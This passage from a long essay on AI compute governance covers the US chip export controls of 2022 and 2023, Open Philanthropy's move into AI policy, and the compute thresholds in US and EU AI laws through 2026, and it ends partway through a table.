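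For chip-making, the bureau controlled some machines wherever in China they were going, and almost everything else according to the fab it was going to. If an exporter knows that a Chinese fab makes advanced chips, any item under US jurisdiction needs a licence, even an old or ordinary one. The press release of the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists what counts as advanced:

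- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 or 14 nm and below, if their transistors rise above the surface of the wafer;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

The limit for logic chips matched Khan's judgement that leading AI chips needed 16 nm or less. The bureau applied the presumption of denial to Chinese-owned fabs but considered foreign-owned fabs in China case by case, a concession that mattered to South Korean firms with large plants there. It also required licences for parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own chip-making machines.

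Another provision requires US citizens and companies to get a licence before they support the production of advanced chips in China, even if they are only servicing foreign-made machines that no other US rule covers. Earlier law had generally restricted such work only when people knew that it helped a weapons programme or foreign military intelligence. The bureau argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which passes commercial technology to the armed forces, made it hard to know how chips would be used. It therefore required a licence even when people could not tell what the chips were for.

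The controls reach furthest through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to an item made abroad if the item, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. For example, a Chinese company might design an AI chip and hire TSMC to make it in Taiwan. Because TSMC's fab uses American machines, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver the chip to China if it is above the performance limit. The export lawyer Kevin Wolf, quoted in CSET's *An Act of War*, pointed out that every chip factory in the world uses at least some American tools, so the rule can reach any chip. The bureau extended the rule to a broader range of goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. These organisations included several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

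### How the restrictions fit together

Nvidia had disclosed on 1 September that the government was blocking sales of its best chips to China. Critics said this would help Chinese chip designers, who had struggled to find customers because Nvidia's products were better. By one estimate, Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China. In 2020, Flynn had raised the same objection to chip controls. In CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published soon after the October rule, Allen agreed that a ban on chip sales alone would make little sense. He thought the October measures overcame this objection because each one blocked a way around another.

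A Chinese AI company that cannot buy from Nvidia might turn to a Chinese chip designer. That designer relies on American design software and, for its best products, on a foreign factory. The foreign direct product rule stops that factory from making high-end AI chips for it. The designer could illegally copy old software and use a Chinese factory instead, but that factory can no longer import advanced American equipment, and the Chinese companies that might build replacements cannot get American components. Allen called these four measures chokeholds and described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill".

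China's leading chip-maker, SMIC, had reached mass production at 14 nm that year, eight years after Intel. The rule cut off equipment for that production line, including older equipment, so Allen concluded that the US wanted to put the line out of business, not only to stay ahead of China.

Flynn described one weakness of the 2015 ban on selling Intel processors to Chinese supercomputer centres, and Allen noted another, that shell companies had kept supplying Intel chips to a military university covered by the ban. Banning sales only to military buyers therefore did not keep chips from the military. The 2022 rule covered every buyer in China and also restricted chipmaking equipment, which was more drastic than the sequence Khan had proposed in 2021.

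Allen also pointed out that the chip restrictions covered American companies operating in China but not Chinese companies operating in other countries, such as India. A Chinese cloud company could order, for example, 10% more chips than its data centres abroad needed and smuggle the surplus home. He thought the bureau had too little money and staff to enforce the rule, since China and Russia now had much more to gain by evading it.

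### Measuring a chip

To apply the rule, officials needed a number that separated AI chips from other chips. The number they chose is now called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each of the numbers that the chip works with. The limit is 4,800. Nvidia rates its A100, which came out in 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is

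312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 can also do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which again gives a score of 4,992 (624 × 8). Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. Allen gives the limit as 300 trillion operations a second, which gives a score of 4,800 at 16 bits.

The A100 was only 4% above the limit, but its successor, the H100, scored 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice the speed used in this calculation, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers in one of its inputs because they are zero. The official measure does not count the gain from this shortcut.

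Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Allen explained that the White House wanted to restrict chips designed to work together in data centres, but not powerful chips for single machines such as games consoles. Nvidia could therefore avoid the rule by slowing down the connections between chips, as it did with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. The table below applies the 2022 rule and its 2023 revision to five Nvidia chips.

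| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | no | no |

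The H800 matched the H100's speed at the 16-bit arithmetic that matters most in training. Its slower connections were a handicap in large training runs, but engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips communicate less. Chinese developers went on to train large models with the H800, so the limit on communication between chips that Sastry and colleagues later proposed would probably have to be much lower than the H800's 400 gigabytes a second.

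In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, so any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence. That covered the A800 and H800. Buyers might have responded by linking many smaller chips, each below the limit, so officials added a measure called performance density, a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Somewhat weaker chips faced a lighter review. The cut-offs for that review included a score of 2,400 and, for chips scoring below that, a density of 3.2.

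Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its score of 2,368 is just below 2,400, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9. It does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but reads its memory faster, at about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. Neither measure includes memory speed, which matters a good deal for running a finished model. The revised rule therefore limited chips for training more effectively than chips for running models.

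When officials were deciding where to set the limits, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and the other three agencies involved refused, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The revision also covered overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China, one of the gaps Allen had pointed out. The H800 loophole, which the government took a year to close, shows how much the controls depend on technical details.

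### The Netherlands and Japan join

The equipment controls had an obvious weakness, because ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could supply some of the machines that American firms could no longer sell to China. If they did, American firms would lose sales and China would still get its equipment. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, wrote in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, January 2023) that the administration had taken "a risky gamble" by acting without the support of any other country.

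The US had spent months asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to join before it went ahead alone. Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, called the American rule "a down payment" that showed the allies the US was willing to bear costs of its own. In January 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts in Washington, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to impose their own controls, which they announced in March. Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July. The Dutch controls covered ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines and took effect in September. Neither country's rules named China. The US, Japan and the Netherlands together account for nearly 90% of world sales of advanced chip-making equipment, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access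 to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*.

The allies' rules were weaker than the American ones. For example, Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service machines in China, while Americans could not. Estevez played down the difference in a 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He claimed that the talks had brought the three countries "close to parity" and had led to controls on major repairs, which he considered more important than routine servicing.

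Kazuto Suzuki, a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Tokyo, thought Japan mainly wanted to stop China from developing AI for military use. But he said Japan was also following the US, and its government could accept the lost sales but not a conflict with the US. Japan depends on the US for its defence, and the US could also have used the foreign direct product rule to impose the controls without other governments' consent. Estevez recalled that some governments would have preferred this because they could then have blamed the US for the lost sales.

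The agreement is therefore weak evidence that other governments would accept compute controls without pressure from a powerful ally. Keeping allies' cooperation may also be difficult. Mastanduno (2025) compares the chip controls with CoCom, through which Western countries coordinated restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc. CoCom caused serious disputes between allies even though conditions for cooperation were more favourable, and he expects more such conflicts as the chip controls expand.

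### Who shaped the rule

The Wire China's reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously, and their account begins with the first Trump administration. In 2019 that administration put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, but suppliers kept selling to Huawei from outside the US. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. It also put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch to withhold ASML's best machines. Estevez describes the Biden controls as a continuation of this work.

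Meanwhile, two groups outside the administration, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and CSET, were working out what else the same powers could do. Allen considered them the most influential institutions outside government on the question. Congress had set up the commission to study AI and defence, and it recommended chip-related export controls in 2021. Chris McGuire, who led research there, recalled that the commission saw a chokepoint in the supply chain and that the Huawei case had shown the US had the legal tools to use it.

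By 2021 McGuire had joined the Biden administration, along with Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, and Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who had all worked on CSET's reports. Officials had been told to start work on controls for chip-making equipment even before Biden took office. The limits on AI chips were a later extension of that plan. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy and had persuaded the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to cooperate. Biden asked for narrow controls, though he reportedly told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China more generally.

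He approved the controls early in 2022. Officials wanted them in place before Chinese companies could buy the H100, which was about to enter full production. In August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. One former official said the exercises did not prompt the controls but made the need to act quickly clearer. Later that month the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China.

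This account suggests that the research mattered more than the published reports alone would indicate, because some of the people who wrote them later designed the policy. Their influence is easier to see in the limits on AI chips than in the equipment controls, which the Trump administration had begun before they arrived.

### The stated aim and the worry about accidents

Several of these people had links to the community that worries about AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy had funded much of CSET's work, and Matheny had published the paper "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in 2007. These links alone do not show that the rule was an AI safety measure that officials presented as a security measure.

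The public record doesn't support that. The bureau justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, its development of nuclear weapons and missiles, and its use of AI to monitor its own citizens. It was worried about how the Chinese government would use AI that worked as intended, and did not mention systems that might escape human control. In 2026, after leaving office, Estevez also said the aim was to slow the development of AI for military use in China, and he compared access to the best chips with having better radar.

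Sullivan's statements before the rule were also about competition. In a September 2022 speech that Steinfeld (2025) quotes, he called export controls "a new strategic asset". He also said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as semiconductors was no longer enough, and that the US must "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

Some people doubt that the aim was purely military. Dean Ball, who helped write the second Trump administration's AI plan, called the military explanation "a nice lie" and thought the controls were really about economic competition. In *An Act of War* (Palmer 2023), Kilcrease said that the US had picked out areas of technology where China "should not advance" and that the same areas would also drive future economic growth. Neither suggested that the real aim was to prevent accidents.

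Chivvis (2026) finds that AI safety became part of the Biden administration's China policy only late in the term. The main result came in November 2024, two years after the chip rule, when Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

None of this shows what the officials who wrote the rule privately hoped. Someone who feared a catastrophe could have supported the controls because they might leave fewer developers at the frontier, or because a country with a large lead could slow down and test its systems without falling behind. But the rule doesn't require anyone to use the lead that way. According to the notes to ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, leadership in compute gives the US "time, not safety".

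The controls might even make accidents more likely. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead encourages Chinese and American developers to see themselves as racing, which gives each a reason to cut corners on safety. The policy may also make safety agreements harder to reach. According to Chivvis, China often treated talks about reducing risks as a reward for good American behaviour.

### Controls abroad and freedom at home

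The US government could act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed the bureau to issue the rule without a new law. The rule's connection to foreign and military affairs also exempted it from the usual period of public comment, so companies could comment only after it was published. The equipment controls took effect on the day of publication, the limits on Americans' work five days later, and the chip controls two weeks after publication.

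The preparation took far longer, with officials spending nearly two years on the policy and building on research from 2019 and 2020. But once the tools were ready, officials could use them at short notice. In late 2021, when Russia was gathering troops near Ukraine, Sullivan reportedly asked why the foreign direct product rule planned for China couldn't be used on Russia. The US applied it to Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022.

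The export controls suggest that a government can restrict the supply of chips in days if it has prepared beforehand. They are weaker evidence about whether the US would restrict its own AI companies, which could still buy as many H100s as they could afford for data centres at home. The government would have needed a different legal power to limit those purchases, and it would have faced opponents with votes and lobbyists in Washington.

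The US government was willing to impose costs on American businesses. China provided 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, and the three largest American makers of chip equipment complained that the rule was helping their foreign rivals. But the government imposed those costs to keep America's lead in AI. Limiting how much compute American developers could use would have reduced that lead, so the main argument for the export controls was also an argument against limiting compute at home.

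## 2021 to 2023: what AI safety funders and researchers said before and after

In 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had been making grants on AI governance for about five years but still had no list of policies it wanted governments to adopt. In April 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who had led this work since about 2019, published twelve policy ideas. He had written about his doubts along the way, so his posts are a dated record of an influential person changing his mind. Between 2020 and April 2023, the United States restricted chip exports, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another large funder of the field collapsed.

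### Doubt about which policies would help

Muehlhauser was looking for intermediate goals, concrete policy aims that would reduce the risk from AI if achieved. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), he asked whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely, or more likely because countries with lower safety standards would take the lead. He was just as unsure about speeding up AI, which might make politics more cooperative through faster economic growth but would leave less time to prepare.

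He called this "sign uncertainty", because he didn't know whether the effect of reaching a goal would be positive or negative. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing almost nothing. Its expected value is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units

If the worse outcome is a loss of 50 units instead, the grant's expected value falls to 10, and a loss of 67 units brings it to zero. A funder who can't rule out harm on that scale will usually spend the money on something else.

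Muehlhauser returned to the subject in July 2021 in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, posted under his forum name, lukeprog. Longtermists give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. After spending hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, he reported "very little consensus" on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier.

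He expected governments to have more than a few days to act. He guessed that "crunch time", the period in which people would make the decisions that mattered most, would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. A crunch time of several years could still end in a takeoff of a few days, but the length of crunch time is a better guide to whether a legislature could act. Even two years is much longer than the early pessimists had feared.

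In a footnote, he also listed CSET's research on the chip supply chain and OpenAI's work on compute and scaling among the work since 2015 that he had found especially informative. He expected many of the crucial decisions to fall to officials in the US, China and a few other countries, to AI firms with very large amounts of compute, and perhaps to a few semiconductor companies such as TSMC and ASML.

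In mid-2021, Muehlhauser expected to have years and knew where the chokepoints were, but he still couldn't say what governments should do. He nonetheless advised people to build careers and credibility in government so that they could act once the goals were clearer, and he pointed them to Open Philanthropy's new fellowship in US technology policy. People were therefore moving towards policy jobs before the field had agreed on what they should do there.

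A shortage of people also limited Muehlhauser's grants. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were mainly longtermist, and that far fewer had the skills for AI governance. One commenter, weeatquince, doubted that good goals were as hard to find as Muehlhauser claimed, having seen almost nobody take basic steps such as writing out a range of plausible goals.

### Surveys of the field

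Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey that took some of those steps. In October and November 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people whom it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. According to Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, they gave their views on:

- their main plan for how humanity could get through the development of transformative AI safely;
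- how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals;
- other goals worth adding;
- the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI;
- when transformative AI would arrive.

Rethink Priorities expects readers of the survey results to follow a policy on sharing them, so only the survey's design and dates are open to general discussion. At first, people had to request access to the folder of results. In July 2023, one of the two researchers who had announced the survey on a forum (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) opened the folder to anyone with the link. He explained that his view of the risks and benefits had changed, and that the folder had apparently reached the maximum number of individual users.

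The survey, the field's largest effort to compare policy goals, was under way before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the public became excited about AI. It began in the same month as the US chip rule, but the rule is unlikely to have prompted it, because a questionnaire with 53 goals takes a while to write. The published list of topics includes when transformative AI will arrive but not takeoff speed, so even the full results may not show whether people who expected a gradual takeoff were keener on policy.

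The next spring the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed a different group, inviting 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. GovAI's *New Survey* reports broad agreement on many safety and governance practices. These were mainly things for AI companies to do, so the agreement is weaker evidence of a big change from 2021 than it might seem. People who disagree about what a government should require can easily agree that a company should test its model.

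### The twelve ideas

On 17 April 2023 Muehlhauser recalled his earlier doubts and wrote that "much has changed since then". In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) he listed policies he now tentatively thought would reduce the risk. He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for Open Philanthropy or Anthropic, an AI company on whose board he sat. None of the ideas was original to him or ready to put into practice, though experts had begun drafting details for most of them.

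Several of the ideas apply to "frontier AI models", which he defined as models with highly general abilities above some threshold or, more simply, as models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The last column of the table shows how much each idea depends on compute.

| Idea | What it acts on | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on frontier models, with some limits on remote access | Models | Can define which models count |
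| 2. Security features on advanced chips | Chips | Direct control |
| 3. Tracking of advanced chips, and licences for large clusters | Chips and data centres | Direct control |
| 4. Tracking and licences for frontier model development | Developers | At most, defines "frontier" |
| 5. Strict information security for frontier models | Developers | At most, defines "frontier" |
| 6. Safety tests, some by independent auditors | Developers | At most, defines "frontier" |
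| 7. Funding for selected safety research | Researchers | None |
| 8. Funding for research on defensive information security | Researchers | None |
| 9. A narrow antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety and security | Developers | None |
| 10. Mandatory reporting of certain AI incidents | Developers | None |
| 11. Clearer liability for harm | Developers | None |
| 12. Means of rapidly shutting down large clusters and training runs | Data centres | Direct control |

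Only three of the twelve ideas act on hardware. For another, the first on the list, Muehlhauser suggested a threshold of $1 billion worth of compute. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 2,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The other eight ideas need no control of chips, though three of them would need some definition of a frontier model, for which compute is convenient but not essential. If a new lever fully explained the change, more of the ideas would probably involve hardware.

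The count understates what hardware contributes, however. Muehlhauser warned that without tracking chips and clusters, the rest of a compute governance regime could fail because developers might use undeclared compute. A licence for frontier models has the same weakness if the government can't find the data centres, though liability law and research funding don't need support from hardware. Chip features could also help to verify compliance with domestic rules, limit how a buyer used the chips, or shut them down remotely.

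A few of the ideas need time. Incident reports help only if small failures come before large ones and regulators have a chance to learn from them. Liability deters carelessness through the threat of lawsuits, so it depends on courts still working after the harm occurs. A cut-off switch for a data centre could be useful in an emergency that lasts hours, if someone has already installed it.

Muehlhauser treated time partly as something policy could create. In a footnote, he wrote that he cared more about being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period than about slowing it immediately, and that most of his twelve ideas would help with this. This makes the effects of levers and time harder to separate, because a government that can stop a training run has a lever it can use to gain time.

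He deliberately left hardware export controls off the list. He saw pros and cons in them but thought they might be a necessary complement to his other ideas. For instance, restrictions on chip-making equipment helped preserve a single supply chain that governments could later attach safety measures to.

The October 2022 rule still influenced the list. Muehlhauser suggested using its performance threshold to decide which chips to track. He also thought that global rules on AI might spread as the export controls had, with the US acting first and then persuading other countries to join. He already knew in 2021 that chokepoints existed, but by 2023 he had seen a government use them and bring in allies. Seeing this probably influenced him more than another supply-chain report could have, though he did not say that it had changed his mind.

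The footnotes also show that he was still unsure whether some policies would help or harm. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but he now weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they might bring powerful AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again.

### Reactions to the list

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the ideas on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). He would accept some of them if officials applied them liberally, just as new iPhones need regulatory approval but this doesn't delay progress much. He strongly opposed security features on chips, which he thought amounted to "a complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned". He expected them to drive activity underground, and he complained that nobody had modelled the fears behind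 the proposals.

Cowen also objected that Muehlhauser would regulate AI while leaving government subsidies for it alone. This was only partly fair, because Muehlhauser mentioned subsidies in a footnote, though he did not propose ending them. The surveillance objection is more serious. Muehlhauser wanted monitoring that would not leak sensitive information, but his short description did not say which buyers it would cover.

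Lizka (2023) posted a copy of the list on a forum used by people interested in AI risk. One commenter, MathiasKB, had just been complaining about the lack of good concrete proposals and wanted a detailed post on each idea. Another, Arturo Macias, thought current systems were nowhere near general intelligence, so any regulation was premature. MathiasKB's comment suggests that some people who already cared about policy had been short of proposals, as Muehlhauser had been in 2021.

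### ChatGPT and public attention

Muehlhauser did not explain what had changed since 2021, but he said he was publishing because many people had been asking him for policy ideas after recent AI advances and discussion. He also wrote that the political landscape sometimes shifted rapidly and unexpectedly, as it seemed to have done recently. A day later he added a paragraph in favour of "ambitious and thoughtful regulation", citing a survey in which half of the AI experts who responded saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

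The advances and the discussion had come quickly. ChatGPT gave the public an easy way to use a capable language model, and on 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Muehlhauser published his list less than four weeks after the letter. The year's other famous appeal, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, could have influenced officials, but it appeared at the end of May, too late to influence the list.

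Muehlhauser's colleague Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had been much more hesitant shortly before. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, published on 24 February 2023, he called for caution, although he thought governments could be crucial in the long run. He worried that they find it harder than companies to abandon rules that have stopped making sense. More than four months after the export rule and almost three months after ChatGPT's release, he was still not persuaded that governments should act boldly. He took three months' leave that year to work full-time on AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy's newsletter, he worked on standards that could prevent AI companies from deploying dangerous systems.

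In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Alexander Berger, who became sole chief executive in July 2023, judged that AI risk had become more tractable, meaning that extra work on it would achieve more. He cited new legislation, international meetings, the AI safety institutes that several governments had set up, and the much wider range of policies that people were willing to consider. The degree of public interest had surprised him, and rapid progress in AI had raised his estimate of how much it would transform the world. He did not mention chip controls or takeoff speed.

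Open Philanthropy was partly responsible for the public attention, since it had funded the Center for AI Safety. According to Berger, other grantees contributed to the British government's AI Safety Summit and the US executive order on AI, both in late 2023. He believed policymakers would have been slower to act without the foundation's earlier work. A funder has an obvious interest in believing that, but it is plausible, because an official who became worried about AI in early 2023 would have needed advisers, and Open Philanthropy had been paying people to become experts since 2015.

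Some of the growth in policy work also came too early to have been caused by ChatGPT. In October 2023, Muehlhauser discussed hiring in Cotra, Hazell and colleagues' *AMA* (2023), a forum discussion with Open Philanthropy staff. He said his team's strategy had been so unclear for a few years that he was afraid to hire people for jobs that might soon disappear. By 2022 there was "just an insane amount of stuff to do", so he had to hire anyway. He wished he had started hiring by 2021 at the latest.

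The chip rule came out less than three months before the end of 2022, and ChatGPT came out one month before. If Muehlhauser remembered the year correctly, neither can explain most of the extra work. However, he was looking back a year later and did not say what the work was. The field had been growing for years, language models were improving, and the FTX Future Fund was spending heavily on the same causes for most of 2022. Any of these could have brought him more proposals.

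### Money and staff

The Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, collapsed in November 2022 along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he headed. Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about half that year, largely because they depended on the price of Meta shares. The foundation paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and resumed them early in 2023. Its spending is therefore a poor measure of enthusiasm for policy, because it had less money just as the reasons to spend it grew stronger.

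Its grants on catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, according to Berger, while the staff responsible for them only doubled. Most of the increase in grants came before ChatGPT or the chip rule. The growth is consistent with people responding to Christiano's 2018 case for a gradual takeoff. But Meta's share price also rose steeply during the first part of the period, and the figures do not separate policy from technical research. In 2023, staff numbers grew more than grants did.

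In September 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) announced job openings in all its teams working on catastrophic risks. It had nearly doubled its staff in 2022 and had added more than 30 people since. It said grantmaking mattered more than before because less capital was available and more opportunities had appeared after "the global boom of interest in AI risk".

According to its job descriptions, Open Philanthropy aimed to give more than $100 million a year for AI governance and policy. A new head of US policy advocacy would probably direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year, and the description listed Muehlhauser's twelve ideas as examples of policies to work on. The topics for another job, in technical AI governance, began with compute governance and then hardware features for monitoring chips, but also included model testing, technical standards and information security.

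Cotra and colleagues reported that, partway through the application period, the governance team had about 100 applicants and the technical safety team about 50. One staff member attributed the low number of technical applicants to AI companies paying more for the same people. Many applicants also tend to wait until just before a deadline, so the gap might not mean that policy had become more popular than technical research.

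Funding for policy institutions continued in later years. Open Philanthropy made a grant to the RAND Corporation, a large American research institute, in July 2024, and later gave it another $6 million to spend as its president chose. Jason Matheny, RAND's president and the first director of CSET, allocated the money to RAND's centre for technology and security policy.

### What they said about takeoff speed

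None of these people gave a slower takeoff as a reason for turning to policy. This is only weak evidence that it played no part, because someone Christiano had persuaded in 2018 might have taken a gradual takeoff for granted by 2023 and not mentioned it. It is stronger evidence that a new change in expected takeoff speed did not cause the surge of 2022 and 2023.

A later account from the same foundation is consistent with this. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen reviewed what had changed since the foundation began this work in 2015. They listed rapid progress in AI, wider agreement among experts about the worst risks, new experimental evidence of those risks, and AI's importance in international politics. They mentioned access to semiconductors only under the last of these. They also referred to early modelling in which AI that automates software engineering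 starts a feedback loop that greatly accelerates further progress. So the foundation took a faster takeoff seriously while still funding policy work, which would be odd if its interest in policy depended on expecting a slow one.

Yudkowsky's case is stronger evidence because he had never accepted the argument for a gradual takeoff. In March 2023 he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to shut down the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. These proposals are almost entirely about compute, as one would expect if a lever can draw people into policy even when they don't expect more time. But he wrote that AI was advancing far faster than anyone's understanding of how to make it safe, and did not say that discovering a lever had changed his mind. He had turned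 to governments because he no longer expected researchers to solve the technical problem in time, and he asked governments to control chips because large training runs depend on chips.

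## 2023 to 2026: compute thresholds in law

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wanted a limit on how much compute anyone could use to train a model. That October the US government adopted a much milder rule, also based on training compute. Developers could still train models of any size, but they had to tell the government about any that took more than a certain number of operations to train. The European Union (EU) and three US states have since passed laws that use training compute to decide which models or companies have extra duties.

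### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb that training compute equals six times parameters times tokens comes from counting arithmetic operations. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, which makes six in total.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

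6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model falls between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the general American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Analysts can also estimate training compute from the hardware used, as OpenAI's analysts did for AlexNet. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculated that one Nvidia A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that speed, training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 200,000 chip-weeks. They also estimated that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶. These estimates use a rental price they called rather optimistic and exclude the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

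### The laws in order

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers of models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, explain how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order did not require companies to run those tests, but a company with no results to report would have looked irresponsible. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

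The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of harm across society. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. A developer can try to show that its model is safe enough to be exempt from these duties. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law.

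California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely, and yearly outside audits. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law based on size and cost could give people false confidence, because small specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

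A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above the threshold and have annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. That version had a cost test of $100 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Hochul signed the final text in March 2026. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and its definition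 of a frontier model no longer mentions distillation. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. Only large ones must register with the state, publish a framework and send in regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is modelled largely on the other two state laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company could pass that audit with a dangerous model if it had followed its own procedures. Illinois also requires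 an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns, with monthly updates to whoever raised them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Training compute | Money test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological models | None | Report training plans, security and test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
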